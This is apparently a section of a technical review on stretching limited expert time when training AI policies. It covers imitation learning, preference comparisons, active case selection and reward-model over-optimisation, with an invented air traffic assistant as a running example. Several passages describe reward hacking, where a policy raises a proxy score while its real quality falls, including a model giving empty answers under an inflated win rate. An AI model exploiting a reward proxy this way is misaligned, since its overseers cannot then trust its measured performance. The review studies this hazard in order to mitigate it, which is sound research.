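The error of behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to the horizon, rather than exponentially, if the expert's recordings are spread smoothly over a region of situations and the expert's corrections keep the machine steady. The spread matters because the recordings then show what the expert does when slightly off course. Simchowitz and colleagues note that random disturbances to the expert's actions can produce such a spread. In a simulator, developers could nudge the controls while a pilot demonstrates, so that the pilot has to recover. Such disturbances would have addressed the problem with the near-identical laps in the kart experiment,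 but they would hardly be acceptable during an operation on a patient.

More complicated policies may also help. The researchers tested two kinds on one of their artificial machines, which was built so that ordinary behaviour cloning would fail. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, as did policies that carry out several actions before looking again. But this was only one machine, and random inputs avoided the growing error better than any of the learned policies. During training, the ordinary clone's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in use rose, so developers who watched only the held-out data would have thought the policy was improving.

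### When asking the expert helps

The service could use its 40 hours to have the controllers correct the assistant in the simulator. Whether this beats recording more sessions depends partly on how much loss a single error can cause. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When every decision has its own rule, DAgger reduces the growth in loss from H² to μH, where H is the number of decisions in a session. If one bad heading adds at most the equivalent of two lost decisions, the factor for a 200-decision session falls from 40,000 to 400.

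When the same rule applies throughout the session, that advantage largely disappears. Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method then improves on behaviour cloning for every possible set of candidate policies, even if mistakes are easy to repair. They still describe practical benefits of interaction, one of which comes from exploration. A learner may be unable to tell two candidate rules apart from anything the expert normally does, but asking the expert about one unusual situation could show which is right. Standard DAgger would not find that situation because it does not search for informative ones.

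Interaction may also help when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. For example, controllers may rely on information missing from the radar picture, such as what a pilot has just told them. If the best policy available to the assistant differs from the controllers' in 0.1% of decisions, the assistant could lose up to 0.2R over 200 decisions from this alone, and more recordings would not remove that loss.

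*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) studies this case. Its learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, not the expert's policy. The value function gives the expected result of taking a particular action now and letting the expert make all later decisions, and it can be far simpler than the policy. For example, if turning left and turning right are equally good, a value learner only has to learn that, while a policy learner has to predict which one the controller will choose, which may depend on habits with no discernible pattern.

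Their method, OVI, works through a session one decision at a time. It uses what it has learned so far to reach the next decision, then asks the expert what to do in the situations that come up. It picks the candidate value function under which the expert's answers most outscore the learner's current choices. It then makes actions that score well under that function more likely, and repeats the process until the gap in scores closes.

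Viano and colleagues also proved that demonstrations alone cannot replace these questions. They built tasks with only two decisions and two candidate value functions, where a learner without access to the expert still needs demonstrations in proportion to the number of situations. A learner that tries only to match the expert's results may end up in situations the expert never enters, where it has no examples. On the same tasks, OVI succeeds with a single question about a situation outside the expert's record.

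In the experiments, the expert was a trained neural network with 64 neurons in each of its two layers. The learners also had two layers, but with 2 to 64 neurons in each, on the assumption that a small network cannot copy a large one exactly. The non-interactive methods received 10 expert demonstrations, and the interactive methods had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own sessions. The researchers ran each method 50 times on four control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

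With 64 neurons per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. Their results worsened as the networks shrank, whereas OVI did well even at the smallest size and outperformed the other methods throughout. DAgger also queries the expert, so interaction alone did not prevent this decline. A value-based method without interaction also generally deteriorated faster than OVI. The results support the theory that the benefit comes from combining interaction with a value function.

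The evidence doesn't yet show that the method would work in operational settings. The experiments used small tasks, free expert answers, and a simplified version of the method that the theory covers. The guarantee for the full method requires a number of expert answers that grows with the fifth power of the horizon. For a horizon of 200 decisions, that factor alone is 320 billion, so the proof shows that learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a usable estimate of how many answers to collect.

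### How much one comparison reveals

The 40 hours could also go to comparisons, which teach the learner which outcomes are good but not which actions lead to them. Viano and colleagues proved that even a learner that has the exact score for each moment may need a great deal of practice or many expert answers to find out how to reach the good outcomes. A simulator can make the practice easy to get, so the remaining problem is to learn the score.

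The formula given earlier for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is called the Bradley–Terry model. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every clip's score changes none of the predictions. Comparisons can therefore never show whether the better of two plans is good enough to use. The model also implies that if an expert usually prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C must be stronger than either of those preferences. Pooled answers from two controllers who care about different things can easily violate this.

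An answer of "A" or "B" carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. This limit sets a minimum number of comparisons for any task they are meant to settle. There are about 10^158 ways to order 100 plans, which is more than 2^524, so a full ranking takes at least 525 comparisons. At three minutes each, they would take more than 26 of the 40 hours.

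In practice, an expert's answer provides less than one bit of information because experts are not perfectly consistent. It provides almost none if everyone could have predicted it. Suppose the developers know that one of two plans is better by two points, but not which one. The expert has an 88% chance of picking the better plan, so the answer provides about 0.47 bits. If the difference is one point, the answer provides only 0.16 bits.

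By contrast, a demonstrated decision with eight equally plausible options can carry up to three bits, and a session contains 200 decisions. Most of those decisions are predictable, so the actual total is much lower, but demonstrations still provide more information than comparisons. Comparisons, however, can cover behaviour that no expert would demonstrate.

### Directions without data

Developers usually need a scoring rule that also works for new plans rather than a complete ranking of existing ones, and a simple rule can be learned from fewer answers. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the score is a weighted sum of d measurable features. For the air traffic assistant, these might include delay, the number of instructions and the smallest distance between aircraft. The learner then estimates the d weights from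 the expert's answers.

A comparison contains information about a weight only if the two plans differ in that feature. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the true weights lie inside an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the estimate. When the comparisons vary one feature at a time, the ellipsoid's half-width along a feature is

β / √(λ + the sum of the squared differences in that feature),

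where λ is a small constant fixed in advance and β sets the overall level of confidence. Suppose λ is 1. After 99 comparisons in which the plans differed by one unit of delay, the half-width for delay is a tenth of β. If none of the 99 pairs differed in how the plan handled a radio failure, the half-width for radio failures is still β. Further comparisons about delay will never reduce it.

The same problem arises when two features always move together. If every plan with wider spacing also causes more delay, the answers show how the expert values the combination but not each feature. A reward model may predict all the recorded answers correctly and still have the wrong weights. The error only appears once a policy produces a plan that changes one feature without the other, because the recorded answers don't determine whether the expert would approve of that plan.

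### Choosing comparisons

It is hard for a learner to ask the expert about the pairs of sessions that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, because it must first find policies that produce those sessions. Searching for the two policies that differ most along the least certain direction is computationally intractable, even when the situations fit in a table.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues get around this with randomness. In each round, their method fits the weights to all the answers so far, then draws a random set of weights around that estimate, with the widest spread in the directions with the least data. It trains a policy to do well under the drawn weights and asks the expert to compare one session from this policy with one from the previous policy. Over many rounds, the random draws make the method try possibilities that the answers have not yet ruled out.

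They proved that the total shortfall after T rounds, compared with always using the best policy, grows roughly as √(κd³T). The average shortfall per round therefore falls as √(κd³/T), and halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. The number κ is larger when some comparisons can be very one-sided, because the learner gains little information from an obvious answer. With 10 features, d³ is 1,000, so even if κ and all the other factors are set to 1, the average shortfall falls below one point of score only after 1,000 comparisons. At three minutes per comparison, the controllers can make only 800 in their 40 hours.

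A second version of the method collects a batch of candidate pairs and uses experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative measurements, to decide which to show to experts. Several experts can then work through the selected pairs at the same time. How much expert time such selection rules save in practice has to be measured in experiments.

The guarantees hold only if the developers have listed the right features, a single set of weights explains all the expert's answers, and those answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also require a training procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy for any weights. Under these assumptions, choosing comparisons well makes better use of the expert's time, but it cannot reveal that a feature is missing.

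### Pretrained models and structured tasks

A worst-case bound describes the hardest task that fits its assumptions, and nobody has shown that air traffic control is such a task. Its separation rules are the same at every level, and two aircraft on crossing paths pose much the same problem wherever they meet. A learner that exploits these regularities needs far fewer examples than one that learns each situation separately. The improvement with longer sessions in the Atari game also shows that a real task can be easier than the bounds suggest. Foster and colleagues think that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain when cloning becomes unstable in practice or when interaction helps.

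Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general data, makes the bounds even harder to apply. The formula ln(M/δ)/n treats all M candidate policies alike, whereas a pretrained model starts out strongly favouring some. Fifty sessions may be enough for a useful guarantee if pretraining leaves the equivalent of 1,000 serious candidates, but not if it leaves 2^1000. No one knows how to calculate this number for a large model and a particular airspace. Pretraining may also have made the right policy very unlikely, in which case the model behaves more like a learner that cannot represent the expert.

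In other respects the bounds may be too optimistic. They assume the policy will work under the same conditions as in the recordings, so they no longer apply once the service redraws its routes. General knowledge also cannot supply purely local facts. If two neighbouring sectors have agreed on an exit level for one kind of flight, and neither the recordings nor the earlier training data contain that agreement, the model can only guess the level.

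To find out more, the service could train the assistant on 10, 25 and then all 50 sessions and test each version in the simulator. If performance is still rising steeply at 50, more recordings are probably worth making. If it has levelled off, the controllers' time may be better used elsewhere. But the results will mostly reflect ordinary traffic, so performance could level off while the assistant still has no example of a situation that arises in one session in 100.

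## Experiments on choosing which cases the expert sees

Most moments in a session are routine, and a label for a routine moment teaches the assistant little. Active selection means choosing which cases to show the expert instead of drawing them at random. At 90 seconds per instruction, the two controllers in the invented example could label 1,600 of the assistant's decisions in their 40 hours, which is eight complete sessions. If a program could find the one decision in ten that most needs a label, the same hours would cover 80 sessions. Worst-case bounds don't show whether this works on ordinary tasks, so researchers have run experiments.

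In almost all of these experiments, the expert was a trained network, an optimisation program or a language model, so the savings are in labels rather than hours of a person's time.

### Selection rules

One common rule picks the situations in which the policy is most uncertain, meaning that its probabilities for the possible instructions are most evenly spread. If the policy gives "turn left" and "turn right" 50% each, the rule picks that situation before one where the policy gives "turn left" 95%. The rule misses situations in which the policy gives a wrong instruction a high probability. It also sends experts borderline cases, on which the physicians in HealthBench were most likely to disagree.

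A program can instead train several copies of the policy, called an ensemble, and request labels where the copies choose different actions. The copies tend to differ where training data are scarce, but they may also differ where several actions are equally good. If two controllers habitually resolve the same conflict in different ways, more labels will not make the copies agree, and the program may keep requesting them.

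Novelty rules measure how far a situation is from those the expert has already labelled, regardless of the action. This avoids the problem of equally good actions, but it requires a sensible measure of distance. On a radar picture, for example, moving one aircraft by two miles may change nothing or create a conflict.

Other programs use a second model to estimate the risk that the policy will fail if it continues, and call the expert when that risk passes a threshold. This focuses the expert's attention on serious mistakes, although the risk model must learn from failures, which are rare in the recorded data.

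When an expert compares two options, a program can choose a pair with a large predicted gap in quality. Suppose a reward model scores plan A at 3 ± 0.5, plans B and C at 2 ± 1 each, and plan D at −1 ± 0.5. A rule that picks the most uncertain comparison would pair B with C, because the expert's chance of preferring B could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The large-gap rule would instead pair A with D, although the expert is at least 95% likely to prefer A. By the earlier calculation, such a predictable answer contains almost no information, yet the large-gap rule did best in one of the largest experiments on language models.

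Cases chosen by any of these rules are a skewed sample, so the service would still have to spend some of its 40 hours on cases drawn at random to estimate the assistant's overall error rate.

### Requests for help in simulated control tasks

DAgger has the expert label every situation the learner reaches. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, requests help in only some of them. It decides when to do so using disagreement within an ensemble and a separate network that assesses safety. Developers set a target share of situations in which to call the expert, and the method adjusts its threshold accordingly.

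Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, tested ThriftyDAgger against their own method, CRSAIL, which uses novelty alone. CRSAIL works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developers train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy performs the task without any new labels. For each state it passes through, the program measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labelled.
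3. The program sets a cutoff so that a chosen share of those distances lies above it.
4. The policy performs a whole episode. Afterwards the expert labels only the states whose distance exceeds the cutoff.
5. The developers add the labels to the data, retrain the policy and return to step 4.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets thresholds by ranking past cases. Suppose the policy passes through 999 states in step 2 and the developers choose a share of 93%, the share the researchers used for two of their three tasks. The cutoff is then the 70th smallest distance. At first nearly every state qualifies for a label, but the cutoff stays fixed while the labelled data grow, so fewer states lie beyond it as training continues. Conformal prediction normally guarantees what share of future cases will fall within the threshold, but the guarantee does not strictly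 hold here because the policy changes during training and successive states resemble each other.

The tasks were balancing a double pendulum, pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm, and keeping a one-legged robot hopping. The expert for each task was a policy the researchers had trained by trial and error. The table gives the average number of labels each method requested over a full training run. The number in brackets is how many of 25 runs had the learner reach at least 95% of the expert's score.

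| Method | Double pendulum | Robot arm | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 15,554 (25) | 2,000 (25) | 10,194 (25) |
| EnsembleDAgger (disagreement) | 1,557 (22) | 1,083 (25) | 8,790 (25) |
| ThriftyDAgger (disagreement and risk) | 1,519 (22) | 1,291 (17) | 2,816 (22) |
| CRSAIL (novelty) | 545 (25) | 565 (25) | 3,738 (24) |

CRSAIL needed the fewest labels on two tasks. It did less well on the hopping robot, where even the expert usually falls after a few hops. The expert's record therefore already includes failing states, so an unfamiliar state is a weaker sign of trouble.

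These totals exaggerate the saving over DAgger, which kept collecting labels long after its policy had matched the expert. On the robot arm, DAgger needed an average of 488 labels to first reach the expert's level, and CRSAIL needed 219. By that measure CRSAIL saved 55% of the labels, compared with 72% over the full run. On the hopping robot, the saving falls from 63% to 37%. But a developer can stop early only with a reliable way to tell that the policy is good enough. Firouzkouhi and colleagues had a simulator score, which they averaged over 100 test episodes after each round.

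Two further demands on the expert would matter more if the expert were human. Every run began with at least 1,000 labelled states from demonstrations, more than CRSAIL later requested on either of its two best tasks. The researchers also tried several threshold settings for each method before choosing one, unless an earlier paper had supplied it. These trials took only computing time because the expert was a program, but a human expert would have to provide new labels for each.

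### Experts who step in unasked

ThriftyDAgger and CRSAIL are system-gated, meaning a program decides when the expert is needed. In expert-gated training, the expert watches the learner and takes over if trouble seems likely.

If a system can call for help in the middle of an episode, the expert must stay available and grasp an unfamiliar situation quickly. CRSAIL avoids this by sending its questions after the episode, so the expert can answer them at any time. But an expert labelling an isolated moment must first work out what was happening, which could take longer than labelling several consecutive moments. An expert who instead decides when to step in already knows the situation, but has to watch everything. If the simulator runs at normal speed, 40 hours of the controllers' time will cover at most 40 hours of traffic, however rarely they intervene.

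Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried to make supervision easier and to learn more from each intervention. In one of the few experiments in this area with people as the experts, five students with driving licences supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. About once a second, the screen showed where the car would go over the next ten steps if it continued its current action. If the forecast looked dangerous, the student took over with a game controller.

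The method, called PPL, then assumes that the student's action would also have been better than the car's in the next four forecast states, and trains the policy to prefer it there. Extending this assumption too many states ahead lowered the success rate, because a correction that suits the car's situation now may not suit a later one. The same limit would apply to the air traffic assistant, since a heading that resolves a conflict now could create another a minute later.

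The researchers compared PPL with six other interactive methods, each trained for 10,000 steps. The students themselves completed 95% of their drives.

| Method | Who decides when the person acts | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Person | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | Person | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | System | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | System | 3,800 | 36% |
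| IWR | Person | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | Person | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | Person | 6,900 | 1% |

Neither arrangement is consistently better, since the best method and the three worst are all expert-gated. A further test suggests that PPL's lead comes mainly from how it uses each correction. With a trained network in place of the student, PPL succeeded on 81% of drives, but on 42% when the researchers removed the preferences over forecast states.

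The experiment also shows that researchers can underestimate human effort when they use a simulated expert. When the system chose when to call for help, the students controlled the car for only 10% to 20% more steps than the trained network did. When the expert chose, the students used between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many steps as the network. The network took over only when the forecast showed a violation or the car was too slow, whereas the students could also intervene when the car did not drive as they wanted.

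Even the count of 2,900 steps leaves out the other 7,100, which the student had to watch. This was a small burden because a whole training run took about 12 minutes, but supervising a few hours of mostly uneventful air traffic would be far more tiring. The students also had a skill that millions of people share, so the study doesn't test the method with scarce experts.

### What the expert knows when labelling

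A label's value also depends on what the expert knew when giving it. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) simulates a clinic that must accept or refuse each patient during the call and assign those it accepts to one of four physicians. About 100 patients call per session. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a clinic that fills its appointments early has to turn some of them away.

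The experts were three optimisation programs, each of which labelled about 400,000 decisions. The first planned with full information about later calls, the second planned without allowing for uncertainty, and the third planned against up to 30 simulated futures. An optimal plan with full information about later calls refused only 1.2% of urgent patients, but a policy cloned from the first expert refused 15%, because the learner could not copy decisions that depended on calls nobody had yet received. A policy cloned from the third expert, with 30 simulated futures, refused 6%.

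Gawas and colleagues then tried interactive training, with the same number of simulated sessions spread over 400 rounds. It helped mainly when the expert knew the future. For the other two experts, cloning in a single round already worked well.

Any method that collects labels after an episode runs this risk, because controllers who have watched how a session ended may recommend an instruction that makes sense only in hindsight. Developers could reduce the risk by hiding everything that happened after the moment being labelled. The clinic study provides little evidence about saving expert time, however, because its experts labelled every decision. At 90 seconds per label, 400,000 labels would take one person 10,000 hours.

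### Two conflicting results for language models

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about choosing comparisons for training language models. Both use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. For each judged pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a fixed copy of the model as a reference.

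*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 openly available models. An ensemble predicted each answer's score and how uncertain that score was, and a selection rule used the predictions to choose two answers. A large language model, standing in for human judges, rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instruction. The researchers retrained the ensemble on the results before moving to the next batch of prompts.

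They proposed two rules that look for large gaps in quality between answers. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty allows, as in the example of plans A and D. DRTS draws a random plausible score for each answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. The table shows, in points out of 100, how much each rule improved an 8-billion-parameter model on four tests covering mathematics, following instructions, factual knowledge and human preference. The last column gives the improvement in a reward model trained on the same pairs.

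| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain on the four tests | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large model's answer over small model's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

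The two large-gap rules gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 judged pairs than random selection did with 60,000. This result is the basis for the claim that selection can match or beat other methods with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

The last row of the table casts doubt on how much of that gain came from the judge. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family, and treats the large model's answer as the better one. It produced the biggest gain on the four tests without using any judgements. The trained model may therefore have learned mostly from good answers written by stronger models. That would also explain why obvious comparisons were so useful, since DPO learns from the text of the two answers as well as from the verdict.

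The reward model's results better indicate how many expert judgements selection can save, because the model's purpose is to predict the judge's decisions. When used to train the reward model, DeltaQwen did far worse than random choice, and the large-gap rules beat random choice by only 3 to 6 points. The reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the result from the full set without active selection, so selection reduced the number of pairs needed by about a third.

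*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection while the model was learning from its own answers. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers whose quality differed most, judging by the model's own probabilities. The comparison method chose pairs at random, with the same number of labels and training steps.

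The win rate is the share of cases in which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of model, dataset and judge, including all six in which a version of GPT-5 was the judge. With the standard GPT-5 as judge, the win rate was 54.7% for random choice and 49.0% for active selection. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

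### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | One, with 8 billion parameters | Four, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Source of answers | 30 other models | The model in training |
| Selection rule | Large gap predicted by an ensemble | Uncertain prompts, then large implied gap |
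| Judge | One large language model | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
| Main measures | Four ability tests and a reward-model test | Win rate and change in general ability |
| Amount of data | Results at many dataset sizes | Results at the end of one fixed budget |

The studies largely agree on the effect of selecting by uncertainty alone. Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain pairs gave smaller gains on the four tests than choosing pairs at random. But the active method that Oh and colleagues tested also favoured large gaps, so the selection rule cannot easily explain the whole difference.

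The source of the answers is a more likely explanation. A pool from 30 models contains both very good and very poor answers, and some are better than anything the trained model could write. Answers from a single model are more alike, so a selection rule has less to choose from. DeltaQwen's success without a judge supports this explanation, but neither study varied the source of the answers while keeping everything else the same.

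A selection rule that speeds up early learning could still finish level with random choice, and a comparison at the end of one budget would not show the early benefit. Win rates can also mislead. In one run described by Oh and colleagues, the judge's win rate rose above 70% while the model ended up giving empty answers to all 16 test prompts.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may at least protect fragile models from such collapses. In the harmlessness task, one model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general ability tests with random selection and nothing with active selection. But in another combination, the model lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained slightly with random selection. Each average covers only three runs, so the protective effect is uncertain.

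They also object that active selection took 20 times as long per training round, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters when a program supplies the labels almost instantly. If a controller spent three minutes on each comparison, the extra computing time would be minor, provided that the model learned more from the selected comparisons.

Given these two studies, choosing pairs at random is a sensible default for the air traffic service if the assistant generates every candidate plan itself. Adding plans from hand-written rules, a search program and earlier versions of the assistant would give a selection rule a wider range to choose from. But if all the candidates are poor, no selection from them will show the assistant what a good plan looks like.

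### Adding the model's own labels

Another approach is to have the expert label a few difficult cases and let the model label the rest. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applied this to mathematics and physics questions. The model answers each question eight times. If the same final answer comes up often enough, the program treats it as correct and marks it as better than the least common answer.

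The expert reviews up to 300 pairs per round. Some come from questions on which the eight answers vary most. Others come from questions on which the answers agree, but which are very different from the questions the expert has confirmed the model got right. These are meant to catch confident mistakes, which rules based on uncertainty miss. In the final round of tests with Llama3-8B, an older model, between 83% and 87% of the pairs chosen in this way were wrong. The model also writes new questions similar to the ones it has answered correctly, and labels them itself.

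The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly after four rounds, or 1,200 expert labels.

| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Best existing selection rule | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| CoAct with expert labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Full CoAct | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Selection usually beat random choice with this model, unlike in the study by Oh and colleagues. Two of the three existing uncertainty rules did better than random choice on all three tests, and the third did better on all but competition mathematics. Selection may have helped more here because the questions had definite answers or because the budget was much smaller. CoAct's own selection did worse than the best existing rule until the researchers added the model's labels and new questions, so its lead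 came from the extra data. Selection helped less with a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, which scored between 93.6% and 94.8% on school mathematics with every method.

GPT-5 acted as the expert and was given the correct answers. Results were similar when the researchers withheld the answers, and they concluded that a strong language model can replace human labellers. That is plausible for questions a strong model can already answer, but no comparable substitute exists for a controller's knowledge of one sector.

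Self-labelling would also be riskier in air traffic control. Xu and colleagues found that answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be correct, but they tested only questions with objective answers. An assistant trained on two controllers' sessions could propose the same instruction eight times because both controllers share a habit. The program would then label that instruction correct and might never send the case to either controller.

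## Experiments on training against a reward model built from few judgements

Forty hours will give the air traffic service only a few hundred expert judgements, however well it chooses its cases. Training a policy can require scores for tens of thousands of outputs, so the service would need a reward model to produce them.

Training against a reward model is risky because it reinforces any output with a high score, whether the output is good or the reward model overrates it. Suppose the two controllers compare pairs of plans, and the plan with fewer instructions is nearly always better. The reward model may learn only that fewer instructions are better. At first the assistant drops needless instructions, and the controllers approve. Later it drops necessary ones, and its score keeps rising while its plans get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

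### How the amount of data affects over-optimisation

Tracking over-optimisation takes many expert judgements at every stage of training, which is expensive when people make them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train other, mostly much smaller, reward models. They then selected answers that these models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and measured how the gold score changed.

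The simplest way to do this is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. The number α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidate answers. If a worse reward model doubled β, it would come at about 12 candidates, and the best gold score would be half as high. When training changes the policy itself, the curve has log d in place of the second d, but the gold score still rises and then falls.

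With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The two controllers have time for only 800 comparisons. But the threshold may be lower for current language models, because some can grade work moderately well without any expert judgements.

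Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways a reward model can mislead training, one of which is random error. If the errors vary as much as the real differences in quality, an answer that scores two points above average is, under simple assumptions, only one point better. Such errors slow the gold score's improvement but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training comparisons, but beyond some length, making them longer no longer improves them.

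A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Knowing when to stop requires fresh expert judgements, because the reward model's own score is still rising at that point.

### Collecting new judgements as the policy changes

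If the reward model fails on unfamiliar outputs, the expert could judge some of them and the developers could retrain the reward model on those judgements. Gao and colleagues estimated that spreading the same amount of training over k rounds of new judgements would raise the gold score in proportion to log k. By this estimate, going from one round to two would help as much as going from four to eight.

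*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. With only one round, prolonged training pushed the gold model's score below its starting value. Further rounds prevented this, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

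Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the latest round, or a sample of constant size, gave lower gold scores. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling the data, although combining them worked better when the models were larger. Pooling suits a service with few experts, because reusing old judgements takes computing time but no expert time.

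Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model.

### Ye and Benton's experiment

The experiments above gave the reward model only a verdict on each pair. Ye and Benton instead used written assessments, and asked how many a developer needs to match training on the expert's own scores. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on 500 suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read about 300 proposals for AI safety research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment. Two larger Claude models, Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the experts and scored each piece out of 100. The reward model started as a copy of the model in training.

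The researchers trained the policy with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Because only score differences within a group affect training, the researchers measured agreement between the reward model and the expert by how closely their scores correlated across answers to the same prompt.

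In the version that changed only the reward model's instructions, the loop for the stories ran as follows:

1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert assesses and scores them.
2. The expert model turns ten assessments into a rubric, a set of written criteria with guidance on how to score each one. It does this 20 times. The researchers keep the three rubrics that agree best with the expert on 800 other stories, and combine their scores.
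3. The policy trains against those scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 fresh stories. If the average has not fallen clearly, training continues from step 3. If it has, the loop returns to step 1.

The alternative was to fine-tune the reward model to reproduce the expert's whole assessment. Fine-tuned reward models were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

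They reported results as the performance gap recovered:

(expert's score after training − score before) / (score from direct training − score before).

Direct training on the expert's scores raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points. The researchers stopped direct training by hand when the outputs became too repetitive, so 100% means matching the score at that point rather than reaching a natural limit.

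| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided grader | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance in the instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The unaided grader had the expert's grading instructions but none of the expert's assessments. Its results overstate how well it works without the expert, because the researchers used the expert to pick the best point in training for each policy. For research plans, a grader with expert guidance in its instructions did no better than the unaided one. Haiku 4.5 was already a reasonable judge of such plans, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance. For stories, most of the gain came before the first update of the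 rubrics.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed far more data. For stories, the largest budget was 20,000 assessments at the start and 10,000 more at each update. The smallest was 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update, and the same budget was enough to recover the whole gap for research plans. Training on too few assessments made the story grader agree with the expert less than it had before.

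The later assessments were useful because they covered outputs that the original policy would never have written. When the researchers restarted the story policy's training from the beginning, reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round did not. All of them had agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, so testing them on those stories would not have shown which were safe to train against.

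It took about 1,000 expert-scored samples to measure clearly how well a reward model agreed with the expert, and the rubric method used most of its budget on choosing rubrics and watching for over-optimisation. In some later rounds, the expert's score for the policy fell even though the reward model's scores still correlated positively with the expert's. One possible reason is that a policy can suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy, which lowers its score by more than many small improvements raise it.

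The researchers also tested whether the choice of samples mattered. They compared random samples with samples where the reward model's repeated scores varied most, and with samples where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither rule made the reward model agree better with the expert than random sampling did. They chose only a handful of examples for the instructions from a pool of about 100, and did not train policies to compare the rules, so active selection might still help with larger sets.

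Suppose a controller in the invented example needs ten minutes to write an assessment of a plan. The 40 hours would be enough for 240 assessments, whereas the smallest fine-tuning budget would take 500 hours before training began. Writing a rubric from ten assessments would take less than two hours, but each check of 100 new plans would take nearly 17 hours. The service would have time for a rubric and two such checks, with about five hours left over.

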